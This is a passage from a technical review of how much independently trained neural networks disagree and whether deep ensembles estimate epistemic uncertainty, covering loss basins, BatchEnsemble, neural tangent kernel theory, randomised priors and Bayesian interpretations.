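- A low-rank Gaussian varies the weights only along the few directions in which they moved most during that stretch.
- Random-direction sampling steps away from the trained weights along randomly chosen lines.

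Samples from all four methods made predictions close to those of the network they started from. Larger steps increased the disagreement but lowered the accuracy, so separately trained networks disagreed more at a given accuracy. This gap was wider for harder tasks and stronger networks.

The difference also appeared on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers showed CIFAR-10 networks SVHN photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and measured how far the predictions of five samples from each method diverged from their average. The divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.155 for random directions, 0.153 for checkpoints within one run, 0.087 for the low-rank Gaussian and 0.034 for the diagonal Gaussian. The printed formula sums the five divergences instead of averaging them, so these values may be five times the mutual information. In either case, independent runs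 diverged 2.5 times as much as the random-direction samples and 11 times as much as the diagonal Gaussian samples.

A stronger competitor is cyclical sampling, which repeatedly raises the learning rate to push a single network out of one solution, then lowers it so the network can settle in another. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these solutions still differed less from one another than separately trained networks did.

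Networks trained from different seeds can be connected by a path of low loss and still compute different functions. Fort and colleagues traced one such curved path between two trained networks. Accuracy hardly changed along the path, but the predictions did.

### Starting weights or data order

Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the data order separately and found that each added disagreement between the networks, with the starting weights contributing more. The data order mattered more at higher learning rates. Runs on a GPU differed slightly even with both fixed, because GPUs don't always do arithmetic in the same order.

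Summers and Dinneen found that different sources of randomness made networks differ about equally. They trained 100 networks for each source and compared the labels that pairs of networks gave to CIFAR-10 test images. Pairs disagreed on 10.7% of images when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% when only the data order varied, and 10.7% when everything varied. They still disagreed on 10.6% when the only difference was a one-bit change to a single starting weight. The pattern was the same for a small language model.

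One proposed explanation is that training amplifies any difference between networks. In one pair of runs whose initial weights differed by a single bit, the accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by 10.4 points after three. If so, any source of randomness that alters the weights at all would lead to about the same final disagreement. Handwritten digits are an exception, since a one-bit change produced only 0.30% disagreement, compared with 0.54% for new starting weights.

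Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, reviews the conflicting results and notes that Fort and colleagues used a learning rate below the optimum. Jordan also reproduced the one-bit result but found that it depends on the length of training. Plausibly, the starting weights matter more when training is short or uses a low learning rate because the network stays closer to them.

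The type of task or network may matter too. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks for each source of randomness. Starting weights caused the most disagreement between networks on tables of numerical features, while the sources differed little in their effect on images. Because each kind of data had a different architecture, the experiment can't show whether the data or the architecture explains this difference. In the parentheses experiment, Li and colleagues found starting weights and data order equally influential.

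Assigning each source of randomness a share of the total is also misleading. *The FID Lottery* (2026) examines image generators, whose training uses random noise as a third source. Varying only the noise reproduced 77% of the full standard deviation of a quality score across seeds, varying only the starting weights 67%, and varying only the data order 51%. Squared, these add up to about 130% of the variance, so the effects overlap. These figures describe the spread of a score, not disagreement on individual inputs. The simplest choice when building an ensemble is to vary all the sources.

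### How much variety one basin holds

Fort and colleagues examined networks close to fully trained ones in weight space. Networks that branch off earlier in training might differ more from one another while staying in the same region.

To define the region, researchers use the loss barrier between two sets of weights θ and θ′. It is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

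where L is the loss. This is how far the loss rises along the straight line between the networks, above a straight-line mix of their own losses. Two networks share a basin if the barrier is close to zero. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained identical copies of a network with identical data order and perturbed one of them. Changing a single weight early in training reliably led to a barrier, but the same change later on did not.

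Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, used this stability to build ensembles inside one basin. They trained a network past the unstable phase, made five copies and finished training each with its own data order. In a second version, they also trained each copy to imitate one member of an ordinary deep ensemble (distillation). The table gives test accuracies for residual networks. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

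| Dataset | Average single network | One basin | One basin, distilled | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.4% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.4% | 59.8% | 62.6% | 62.9% |

On CIFAR-100, the one-basin ensemble recovered about half of the deep ensemble's gain without distillation and nearly all of it with distillation. A single basin therefore contains ensembles almost as accurate as a deep ensemble, but finding them required training a deep ensemble first. The result was weaker for Vision Transformers on Tiny ImageNet, where the distilled one-basin ensemble scored 42.3% and the deep ensemble scored 44.1%.

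An ensemble whose members all lie in one loss basin can be about as accurate as a deep ensemble, but its members disagree less. Distillation raised the average accuracy of the one-basin members on CIFAR-100 to 75.3%, and averaging their predictions added only 2.2 points. Averaging added 4.7 points for the ordinary deep ensemble and 3.2 for a deep ensemble whose members were also trained by distillation. Lion and colleagues also measured less divergence between members as the ensembles became more connected. The one-basin ensemble is therefore a poorer substitute for estimating uncertainty than its accuracy suggests.

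Lion and colleagues also tested whether networks from different seeds lie in separate basins only because their hidden units are ordered differently. Entezari and colleagues had conjectured in 2022 that this was true of sufficiently wide networks. Algorithms that match the order of the units can bring two networks into the same basin, but doing this for five is harder. When Lion and colleagues averaged the weights of five CIFAR-10 networks in random proportions, accuracy was 72 percentage points lower than that of the individual networks. The gap was 26 points after matching every network to the first, and 15 points after matching all five together. On CIFAR-100, the gap was still 41 points.

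Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its predictions, so even perfectly matching the hidden units of two networks would leave their disagreement unchanged. The loss barrier between the networks reflects how their weights are arranged, so their disagreement has to be measured directly from their outputs.

### Members that share most of their weights

BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, is designed to need only slightly more resources than a single network. All members share one weight matrix W in each layer, and member i has two short vectors of its own, rᵢ and sᵢ. Member i's weight in row j and column k is the shared weight multiplied by the jth entry of rᵢ and the kth entry of sᵢ. For a layer of 512 by 512 weights, four separate networks need about 1,049,000 numbers, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs about 266,000.

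*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. Each method used four members or passes and the same residual architecture, trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the mutual information, averaged over inputs.

| Test images | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
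| Heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.010 |

BatchEnsemble's members barely disagreed, even on images of house numbers. Its negative log-likelihood on ordinary test images was 0.230, close to the single network's 0.237, while the deep ensemble's was 0.152. When the researchers trained small networks on handwritten digits, BatchEnsemble's members gave almost identical labels on ordinary digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing, and their weight vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

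Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight settings open to separate networks. This doesn't show that its members compute similar functions, because a small set of weight settings can still produce very different functions. The measurements are more convincing, but they cover modest networks trained for 75 passes through the data. Wen and colleagues trained larger networks for 250 passes or more and reported better results, but they didn't measure disagreement. BatchEnsemble's members may differ more at that scale. Even fully separate networks don't always differ much, since some graph networks compute nearly the same function from every seed.

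### Is the disagreement the right size?

Networks trained from different seeds can learn different functions that are about equally accurate overall. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and estimated that their accuracies on unlimited new images of the same kind would have a standard deviation of only 0.03 percentage points. The networks still disagreed about individual images. For example, 36% of them classified one photograph correctly, and the rest got it wrong.

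The rate at which two networks disagree can be compared with their error rate. Suppose that a share q of all possible training runs label an image "cat" in a two-class task. Two random runs then disagree on that image with probability 2q(1 − q). If a share q of the images with this vote share really are cats, a random run is wrong on them with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q). Jiang and colleagues showed more generally that average disagreement equals average error if the vote shares are calibrated in this way, and Jordan gives a short proof.

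Summers and Dinneen reported that networks trained from different seeds disagreed on 10.7% of CIFAR-10 predictions, close to their error rate of 10.0%. On ImageNet, the networks disagreed on 20.7% of predictions but had an error rate of 28.1%. The ImageNet networks made many of the same mistakes, so their disagreement understated how often they were wrong. Mislabelled photographs may explain part of the gap.

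Seeds matter more under distribution shift. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the ImageNet classes, Jordan estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.26 points across seeds, compared with 0.03 on ordinary photographs. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five ImageNet networks with accuracies between 74.3% and 74.5% and used each to flag images of unfamiliar kinds. With one detection method, the networks missed between 47% and 85% of the unfamiliar images, depending on the seed.

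The networks in an ensemble can disagree more on harder inputs and still disagree too little. The mutual information of Zamyatin and colleagues' deep ensemble, which measures this disagreement, was almost five times as high on heavily corrupted images as on clean ones, but the ensemble was still badly overconfident on the corrupted images. A calibrated forecast has an average negative log-likelihood (NLL) equal to its average entropy. The ensemble came close on clean images, with an NLL of 0.15 and an entropy of 0.14, but on the corrupted images its NLL was 1.68 and its entropy only 0.59.

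## What the theory of very wide networks says about ensemble variance

The ensemble was overconfident on the corrupted images, but that measurement doesn't show how much its members should have disagreed. For networks with infinitely wide hidden layers, one can calculate that amount exactly as the posterior variance under a given prior. The variance across seeds also has an exact formula, so one can compare the two at every input. They differ, and the formulas show where the difference comes from and how to remove it.

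### From random weights to a trained network

Before training, the output f₀(x) of a single-output network is a sum over the units of the last hidden layer, each multiplied by a random weight. As the layers widen, the central limit theorem makes the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly Gaussian. The untrained network is therefore a draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero. Its kernel k(x, x′), the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, is the covariance of f₀(x) and f₀(x′) across seeds. It depends on the architecture and on the scale of the starting weights.

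Training brings in another kernel. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the error at the training inputs, and those changes also move the output everywhere else. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how strongly:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output at x with respect to all the weights. If the output at x′ is too high by an amount e, a small step of size η to correct it lowers the output at x by ηΘ(x, x′)e.

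In a network of ordinary width, Θ varies with the seed and changes as the weights move. In the infinite-width limit it does neither, roughly because a wider network spreads the same change in output over more weights, so each one moves less. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits. As they increased the width n, the relative change in the weights fell as 1/√n in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the layers between them. They also prove that a wide enough network, trained with a small enough learning rate, stays close to its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights, which is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the input.

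A fixed Θ makes it possible to skip to the end of training. Suppose the loss is squared error. Every step then subtracts from the output at x a combination of the values Θ(x, xᵢ), one for each training input xᵢ, and the coefficients are the same whatever x is. Write c for the coefficients added up over all steps, so that f(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X)c. Training ends when the network fits the labels, f(X) = Y, which requires Θ(X, X)c = f₀(X) − Y. Solving for c gives

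f(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (f₀(X) − Y)

The trained network equals its initial function minus a correction for that function's errors on the training data. At a training input, the correction removes the whole error, so the network outputs the label. If Θ is zero between x and every training input, the correction at x is zero and the network keeps its arbitrary initial value there.

### The variance across seeds

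Write w for the row of weights Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹. The trained output is then

f(x) = wY + f₀(x) − w f₀(X)

The term wY is the same for every seed, so it is the mean of an infinitely large ensemble. The other two terms have mean zero and carry all the disagreement. Their variance is

V(x) = k(x, x) − 2w k(X, x) + w k(X, X) wᵀ

The formula for the ensemble variance doesn't include the labels Y, so in this limit the members of an ensemble trained on shuffled labels would disagree exactly as much at every input as those of one trained on the correct labels.

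Compare this with Bayesian inference from noise-free labels, using the distribution of the untrained network as the prior. The posterior mean is vY, with v = k(x, X)k(X, X)⁻¹, and the posterior variance is k(x, x) − v k(X, x). Expanding the square shows that

V(x) = posterior variance + (w − v) k(X, X) (w − v)ᵀ

The extra term is never negative, and it is zero when w = v. That happens if Θ is a multiple of k, because the multiple cancels in w. In general, the kernels differ in shape, since the NNGP kernel describes which outputs start out similar and the NTK which outputs move together during training.

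An example with one training input x₁ and one test input x shows the effect. Let k be 1 at each input and 0.8 between them, and let Θ be 2 at each input and 1.0 between them. The ensemble's weight on the training label is w = 1.0/2 = 0.5, and its variance at x is 1 − 2(0.5)(0.8) + 0.5² = 0.45. With k as the prior covariance, the weight would be 0.8 and the posterior variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With Θ as the prior covariance, the weight would again be 0.5, but the posterior variance would be 2 − 1.0²/2 = 1.5.

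| | Variance at x before the label | Weight on the label | Variance at x after the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Bayesian inference with prior k | 1 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Bayesian inference with prior Θ | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

No single prior describes this ensemble both before and after training. A prior with variance 1 at both inputs puts a weight of 0.5 on the label only if the covariance between the inputs is 0.5, and the posterior variance is then 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, not 0.45. Training adjusts the ensemble's prediction as if the covariance were 0.5, but the starting functions of its members have a covariance of 0.8.

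Lee and colleagues state that gradient descent on wide networks yields draws from a Gaussian process, but that these are generally not draws from the posterior of any probabilistic model. They note two exceptions. If training changes only the last layer, the tangent kernel becomes k, and the trained networks are exact posterior samples (with variance 0.36 in the example). The other exception is when the tangent kernel is proportional to k, as in a network with no nonlinearity and no biases.

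The formula differs from a posterior in two other ways. First, the variance depends on when training stops. If training stops when half of the error at x₁ is gone, w is 0.25 and the variance at x is 0.66 instead of 0.45. Second, members trained to convergence all reproduce the training label, so they agree at x₁ even if the label is mostly noise. With prior k and a noise variance of 1, Bayesian inference would leave a variance of 0.5 at x₁.

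### Exact posterior samples from linear models

In 2018, two groups proposed changes to ensemble training that would make each member a posterior sample. They started from a model that is linear in its weights, y = xᵀθ + noise, where the noise has variance σ² and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance λ. The posterior covariance of the weights is A⁻¹, where A = XᵀX/σ² + I/λ.

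Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how to draw from this posterior by optimisation alone. For each member, add fresh noise of variance σ² to every label to get ỹ, draw a set of weights θ̃ from the prior, and find the θ that minimises

Σ (ỹᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)² + (σ²/λ) ‖θ − θ̃‖²

The solution is θ = A⁻¹(Xᵀỹ/σ² + θ̃/λ). Inside the brackets, the noisy labels contribute a covariance of XᵀX/σ² and the prior draw contributes I/λ. These add up to A, so the covariance of θ is A⁻¹AA⁻¹ = A⁻¹, which is the posterior covariance. The mean of θ also matches the posterior mean, and a Gaussian is determined by its mean and covariance, so θ is an exact sample from the posterior.

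A single weight with prior variance 1, observed once directly with noise variance 1, has posterior variance 0.5. Each member's solution is the average of a noisy label and a prior draw, (ỹ + θ̃)/2, which also has variance (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Leaving out either the label noise or the randomness of the prior draw halves the variance to 0.25. Leaving out both gives ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, where every member finds the same solution and the variance is zero.

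Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, use the prior draw but leave the labels unchanged. In their anchored ensembles, a penalty pulls each member towards its own anchor, a point drawn from the prior. This gives an ensemble variance of 0.25 in the example, and Pearce and colleagues prove that the method generally underestimates the posterior variance. Drawing the anchors from a wider distribution would fix this (an anchor variance of 2 restores 0.5), but the correct width depends on how tightly the data constrains each weight, which is unknown for a network.

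The underestimate disappears for weights that the data doesn't constrain at all, because these keep their anchor values and so have the full prior variance. It also disappears when weights are perfectly correlated in the posterior. Pearce and colleagues argue that networks partly meet both conditions. For instance, a hidden unit may be inactive at every training input, so the data doesn't constrain its output weight, which affects predictions only at other inputs. On a dataset of Boston house prices, anchored ensembles came closer to an exact Gaussian process as the researchers widened the networks and added more of them, though a small gap remained with 40 networks of 1,024 units each.

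Anchoring also made classifiers less confident on unfamiliar images. The researchers trained groups of five networks on images of clothing and counted how often the groups gave a class at least 90% probability on other kinds of image. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the share was 6.5% for anchored networks and 30.1% for networks without a penalty. On random noise, the shares were 0.6% and 4.5%, respectively. Accuracy on clothing fell from 89% to 88%.

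Osband and colleagues prefer a version that works on functions instead of weights. They add a fixed random network p, the prior function, to each member f and train f so that the sum f + p fits the data. They designed this for reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses actions and learns from rewards. If every reward so far has been zero, the members of an ordinary ensemble may all learn to predict zero, even in situations they have never met. The prior functions make the members' predictions differ in those situations, which encourages the program to explore. This version did much better in their reinforcement learning tests than pulling weights towards a prior draw. They suggest that a prior is easier to impose on a few outputs than on a very large number of weights. They don't claim that the method gives exact posterior samples for neural networks, since the proof requires a linear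 model.

### Adding the missing variance

Randomised priors do not give exact posterior samples in very wide networks, even though these networks are linear in their weights. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains why. In the linearised network, the gradient ∇f(x) serves as the input features. Independent standard normal priors on all the weights would give the function a prior covariance of ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), which is Θ, but the starting function has covariance k.

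The difference comes from the hidden layers. The NTK, Θ, is the sum of the contributions from each layer, and the last layer contributes exactly k because the output is linear in that layer's weights. Training changes all the layers, but the starting function has only the last layer's variance, k, so it is missing the hidden layers' contribution, Θ − k.

Their repair adds this part by hand. For each member, draw a second set of random weights, set its last layer to zero and call the result ψ. Then define

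δ(x) = ∇f₀(x) · ψ

and train f + δ to fit the labels, keeping δ fixed. In the infinite-width limit, δ is independent of f₀ and has kernel Θ − k, so the sum starts out with kernel Θ. Since δ never changes, the training dynamics still follow Θ. Replacing k with Θ in the variance formula reduces it to

Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x)

which is the posterior variance under the prior Θ. In the two-point example, Θ − k is 1 at each input and 0.2 between them. The fixed function adds δ(x) − 0.5δ(x₁) to the trained output, with a variance of 1 − 0.2 + 0.25 = 1.05, and 0.45 + 1.05 = 1.5.

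Adding an independent term can only increase the variance, and it leaves the mean unchanged. He et al. prove that, for noise-free labels, the repaired ensemble's variance at every input is at least that of an ordinary deep ensemble, which in turn is at least that of an ensemble that trains only its last layer. The repaired ensemble therefore makes more conservative predictions.

A more conservative ensemble isn't necessarily better, though. In the example, the repaired ensemble has a larger variance at x after training (1.5) than the ordinary network had before it saw any data (1.0). The repaired ensemble performs exact Bayesian inference, but its prior follows from the architecture, and nobody chose it to express a belief. He and colleagues say they can't tell in general when the extra variance helps, because real models are always misspecified. They expect it to help when the test data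 differs from the training data.

Their experiments partly support this. On a one-dimensional curve with 20 training points in two clusters, only the repaired ensemble matched the exact posterior, while ordinary ensembles and randomised priors were overconfident away from the data. In a larger test, they trained the ensembles on the first 700,000 flights in a 2008 dataset of flight delays and predicted batches from later in the year. The repaired ensembles scored slightly worse than ordinary ones when there was little or no shift and better as the shift grew.

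The results for images were mixed. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, the repair raised the error on new digits by about 0.2 percentage points. The researchers then mixed in images from a different dataset, NotMNIST, and counted every prediction on them as wrong. Among predictions made with more than 60% confidence, the repaired ensembles had an error over 15% lower than the alternatives. When the researchers trained on CIFAR-10 and mixed in images of house numbers, the repair made no clear difference.

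The classification results are also further from the theory. The researchers converted class labels to numbers, multiplied them by a factor that they had to tune, and fit the results with squared error. They found that this factor can set the trade-off between familiar and unfamiliar images, so they partly chose how cautious the predictions were.

### The same variance from a network trained on random targets

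Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2019, flags unfamiliar inputs without an ensemble. It trains a predictor network u on the training inputs, without their labels, to copy the outputs of a target network g with fixed random weights. A large difference between u and g at a new input suggests that the input is unlike the training data.

Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, this error measures the same thing as ensemble variance. Let e₀ = u₀ − g be the difference before training. The predictor follows the same linear dynamics as any other network, so the difference after training is

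e(x) = e₀(x) − w e₀(X)

This has the same form as the disagreement in an ensemble, with e₀ in place of f₀. Since u₀ and g are independent random networks, each with kernel k, e₀ has kernel 2k. The expected squared error is therefore twice the ensemble variance. In the two-point example, the expected squared error is 0.9 and the ensemble variance is 0.45.

The result extends to a predictor and target with several outputs each. Half the squared error, averaged over K outputs, has exactly the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 separately trained networks, computed with a divisor of K. A predictor with four outputs thus gives an estimate as noisy as that of a five-member ensemble, but requires training only one network. The outputs must be independent even though they share all their hidden layers. This holds in the infinite-width limit only because the hidden layers don't adapt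 to the task.

Zanger and colleagues checked the prediction on two-layer networks with ten synthetic training points. Across 5,000 test inputs, the discrepancy between the two measures fell steeply as the networks widened. They also built a target from the same kind of fixed function as δ. With this target, the error is a random draw from the posterior under the prior Θ, with the posterior shifted to have mean zero. Adding the error to an estimate of the posterior mean gives a posterior sample.

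The equivalence implies that the ensemble's variance in this limit depends only on where the training inputs lie, not on the outcomes observed there, as in a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. The members' disagreement therefore can't reveal that the outcome varies erratically in one region and smoothly in another.

### Networks of finite width

In a finite network, Θ also differs from seed to seed, so members disagree both because they start from different functions and because their training corrects errors with different kernels. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, split the variance into a part due to the starting functions, a part due to the kernels, and parts in which the two combine. As the width h grows, the first part approaches V(x) and the others shrink as 1/h. The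 researchers derive this for networks with one hidden layer and extend it to deeper networks with an informal argument and experiments.

The two parts depend on different properties of an input. In a two-dimensional example with 300 networks, the part from the starting functions varied with the distance to the training points, while the part from the kernels varied with the angle to them.

Kobayashi and colleagues also isolated each source of randomness in networks trained in the ordinary way. To keep only the kernel's randomness, they subtracted each member's starting function from its output. To keep only the starting function's randomness, they gave all members the same starting weights, subtracted the function those weights compute, and added a different fixed random network to each member. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar images by the variance across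 five members.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble | Starting functions only | Kernels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.924 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.557 | 0.455 | 0.554 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.791 |

For digits, removing the randomness of the kernel improved detection. For CIFAR-10, the ordinary ensemble did best on both sets. Which part of the variance is better for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on the images.

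The effects were small in a larger network. With eight wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 using cross-entropy, subtracting the starting functions changed each AUROC by at most 0.004. With squared error, it raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.863 to 0.880 and changed the other AUROCs less. The researchers highlighted improvements with a p-value below 0.2, a loose standard.

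A model that starts from zero has only the kernel part. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) study one such model, the random-feature model, in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. It resembles a network whose hidden layer keeps its random starting weights while training adjusts the output weights, which start at zero. Each ensemble member has D random features and is trained on N points, with D larger than N, so it can fit the data exactly.

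Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such members equals a single model with infinitely many features. The variance of the members is therefore their expected squared distance from that infinite model. They conclude that ensemble variance measures how much a prediction would change if the model had more capacity, not if it had more data.

The variance has a Bayesian reading in one special case. If the features are draws from a Gaussian process, it equals

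(Gaussian process posterior variance at x) × ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1)

where ‖h‖² measures the complexity of the infinite model's fit and is the same for every x. The ensemble then ranks inputs exactly as the Gaussian process does, but the level of its variance depends on the number of features. With six training points, going from 200 features to 400 raises the divisor from 193 to 393, so the variance falls by about half without any new data.

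For more realistic features, even the ranking can be wrong. The Gaussian case requires a feature's value at the test input to be partly independent of its values at the training inputs. A ReLU feature of a two-dimensional input has only two random weights, so its values at a few training inputs can determine its value everywhere else. In a simulation with ReLU features, six training points and D = 200, the ensemble variance differed substantially from the posterior variance across the input range.

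The conclusion about capacity applies only partly to ordinary ensembles, because it depends on starting from zero. In the two-point example, the networks are already infinitely wide and the variance is still 0.45. This variance comes from the starting functions, so more capacity wouldn't remove it. An ordinary ensemble of finite networks combines variance from the starting functions with the capacity effect that Dern and colleagues describe.

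### What the limit leaves out

Lee and colleagues found that the linear theory's formulas closely matched the variation across finite networks, and that the linear approximation tracked the training of a wide residual network. But the closed formula for the variance requires squared error, so it doesn't directly cover classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

In the linear theory, all disagreement also comes from the starting function. Training takes tiny steps on the full dataset, so there is no data order to vary. Changing one bit of one starting weight barely alters f₀, so it would barely alter the trained network. Yet in Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 experiment, a one-bit change caused about as much disagreement as new starting weights. Small random batches and large learning rates can amplify differences in a way the linear theory excludes.

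The largest omission is feature learning. If Θ stays fixed, the hidden layers never adapt to the task, whereas practical networks learn features such as edges, textures and words. Theorists can keep feature learning in the infinite-width limit by scaling the weights and learning rates differently. This also changes the variance across seeds, which at large widths shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/width, according to *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). In the limit, every seed gives the same function.

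At a given width, feature learning can reduce the disagreement further. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) derives this for two-layer networks. In deeper networks, it finds that the variance of the kernel can build up from layer to layer when feature learning is strong. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) compares networks that learn features to different degrees. With little feature learning, finite networks always did worse than infinitely wide ones, mainly because of the variance across starting weights. Both ensemble averaging and feature learning reduced this variance.

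The 1/width result is a problem for using seed disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. Widening a network adds no information about the string ")(" in the parentheses task, where the training data supports two opposite answers. But if the networks were wide enough and learned features under this scaling, all seeds would give nearly the same answer, and the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero. Under the scaling that keeps Θ fixed, some disagreement would remain at any width. Disagreement therefore depends on the networks' width and scaling as well as on the data, so lower variance in a wider ensemble isn't evidence of less epistemic uncertainty.

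## Whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian inference

In very wide networks, the variance across seeds generally differs from the posterior variance. This doesn't settle whether an ensemble is a Bayesian method, because practical Bayesian methods for neural networks don't recover the exact posterior either. Researchers still disagree. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) treats ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference once the necessary assumptions are stated, while *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) observes that few people accept them as Bayesian. If the members approximate samples from a posterior, their spread shows how uncertain a prediction remains given the data and some prior. Otherwise, interpreting the spread as epistemic uncertainty needs another justification.

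### A few good points in different modes

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) make the best-known case for the Bayesian reading in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. The usual way to estimate the posterior predictive is to draw weights from an approximate posterior and average their predictions. Wilson and Izmailov point out that the user wants only the average. Estimating it is a numerical integration problem, and the points that best estimate an integral need not be random samples.

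Suppose a posterior has two modes of equal mass. Networks in the first mode give some class a probability of about 90%, and networks in the second give it about 10%, so the posterior predictive is about 50%. Two networks, one from each mode, average to the correct prediction, while a thousand networks from the first mode average to about 90%. Wilson and Izmailov (2021) say in the essay *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* that when a user can use only 10 to 100 networks, their weights should lie where the posterior has a lot of mass and the networks should compute different functions. Training from several seeds tends to find such networks.

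They illustrated this on a one-dimensional regression problem small enough that 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo could provide a near-exact reference. In the gaps between clusters of data, an ensemble of 50 networks was about as uncertain as the reference, while a variational approximation was extremely overconfident. The ensemble's predictions quickly moved closer to the reference as they added networks, but the variational method's predictions hardly changed in accuracy with more samples because all the samples came from one mode.

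The same reasoning led to an improvement, MultiSWAG, which fits a Gaussian around each separately trained network and draws 20 networks from each Gaussian. It needs no more training time than an ordinary ensemble, though predictions take more computation. On blurred CIFAR-10 images it had a lower NLL than a deep ensemble, and much lower when the blur was heavy. Part of that gain probably does not come from the spread within each mode, because a simpler version that keeps only the centre of each Gaussian, and so has one network per training run, also beat the deep ensemble.

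In their 2021 essay, Wilson and Izmailov argue that no inference method for deep networks is exact, so each should be judged by how close its predictions come to the posterior predictive. They say that ensembles are often more Bayesian by that standard than the variational and Laplace methods that are called Bayesian, and they cite comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in support.

But numerical integration needs weights as well as points. The two networks in the example gave the right answer because the modes had equal mass and the average weighted the networks equally.

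### An exact result with a prior learned from the data

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, make the stronger claim that an ensemble's average is an exact posterior predictive. Empirical Bayes means learning the prior from the data instead of fixing it beforehand. The proof has three steps, in which c is the highest likelihood p(D | w) that any setting of the weights reaches.

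1. Choose the prior π that makes the data most probable. The probability of the data under π is the average of p(D | w) over π. An average can't exceed the largest value c, and it equals c only if π puts all its probability on weights that reach c.
2. Update this prior on the data. Bayes' rule multiplies π(w) by p(D | w), which is c wherever π has any probability, and divides by p(D), which is also c. The posterior therefore equals the prior.
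3. Suppose all M members maximise the likelihood. The distribution that gives each of them probability 1/M is then one of the best priors from step 1, and by step 2 it is its own posterior. Its posterior predictive is (1/M) Σ p(y | x, wₘ), which is the ensemble's prediction.

The mathematics is correct, but the conditions are easy to meet. A single network that maximises the likelihood meets them with M = 1, and so do M identical copies of it. Both perform exact Bayesian averaging in the theorem's sense, yet have zero spread at every input. In the parentheses task, the counting and nesting rules fit the training labels equally well, so a prior that gives the counting rule any probability between 0 and 1 is optimal in step 1. The "exact" posterior probability that ")(" is valid can therefore be any number from 0% to 100%. The theorem justifies averaging the members that training happened to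 find, but it doesn't establish whether they differ by the right amount.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that there are infinitely many optimal priors whenever more than one setting of the weights maximises the likelihood, and that their result doesn't identify which prior gives the best uncertainty estimates. They also grant that one could call these priors too strong, because a prior that equals its posterior makes the update trivial. They suggest looking for the most diverse of the optimal priors, or restricting the prior so that it can't put all its probability on the maximisers, but leave both to future work.

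The theorem also assumes that the likelihood has a maximum and that every member reaches it. With cross-entropy there is often no maximum at finite weights, because once a network labels all the training examples correctly, scaling up its last layer keeps raising the likelihood. Bounding the weights restores a maximum, but ordinary runs stop at slightly different likelihoods, so the posterior in step 2 would not weight them equally.

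### Ensembles and variational inference as one problem

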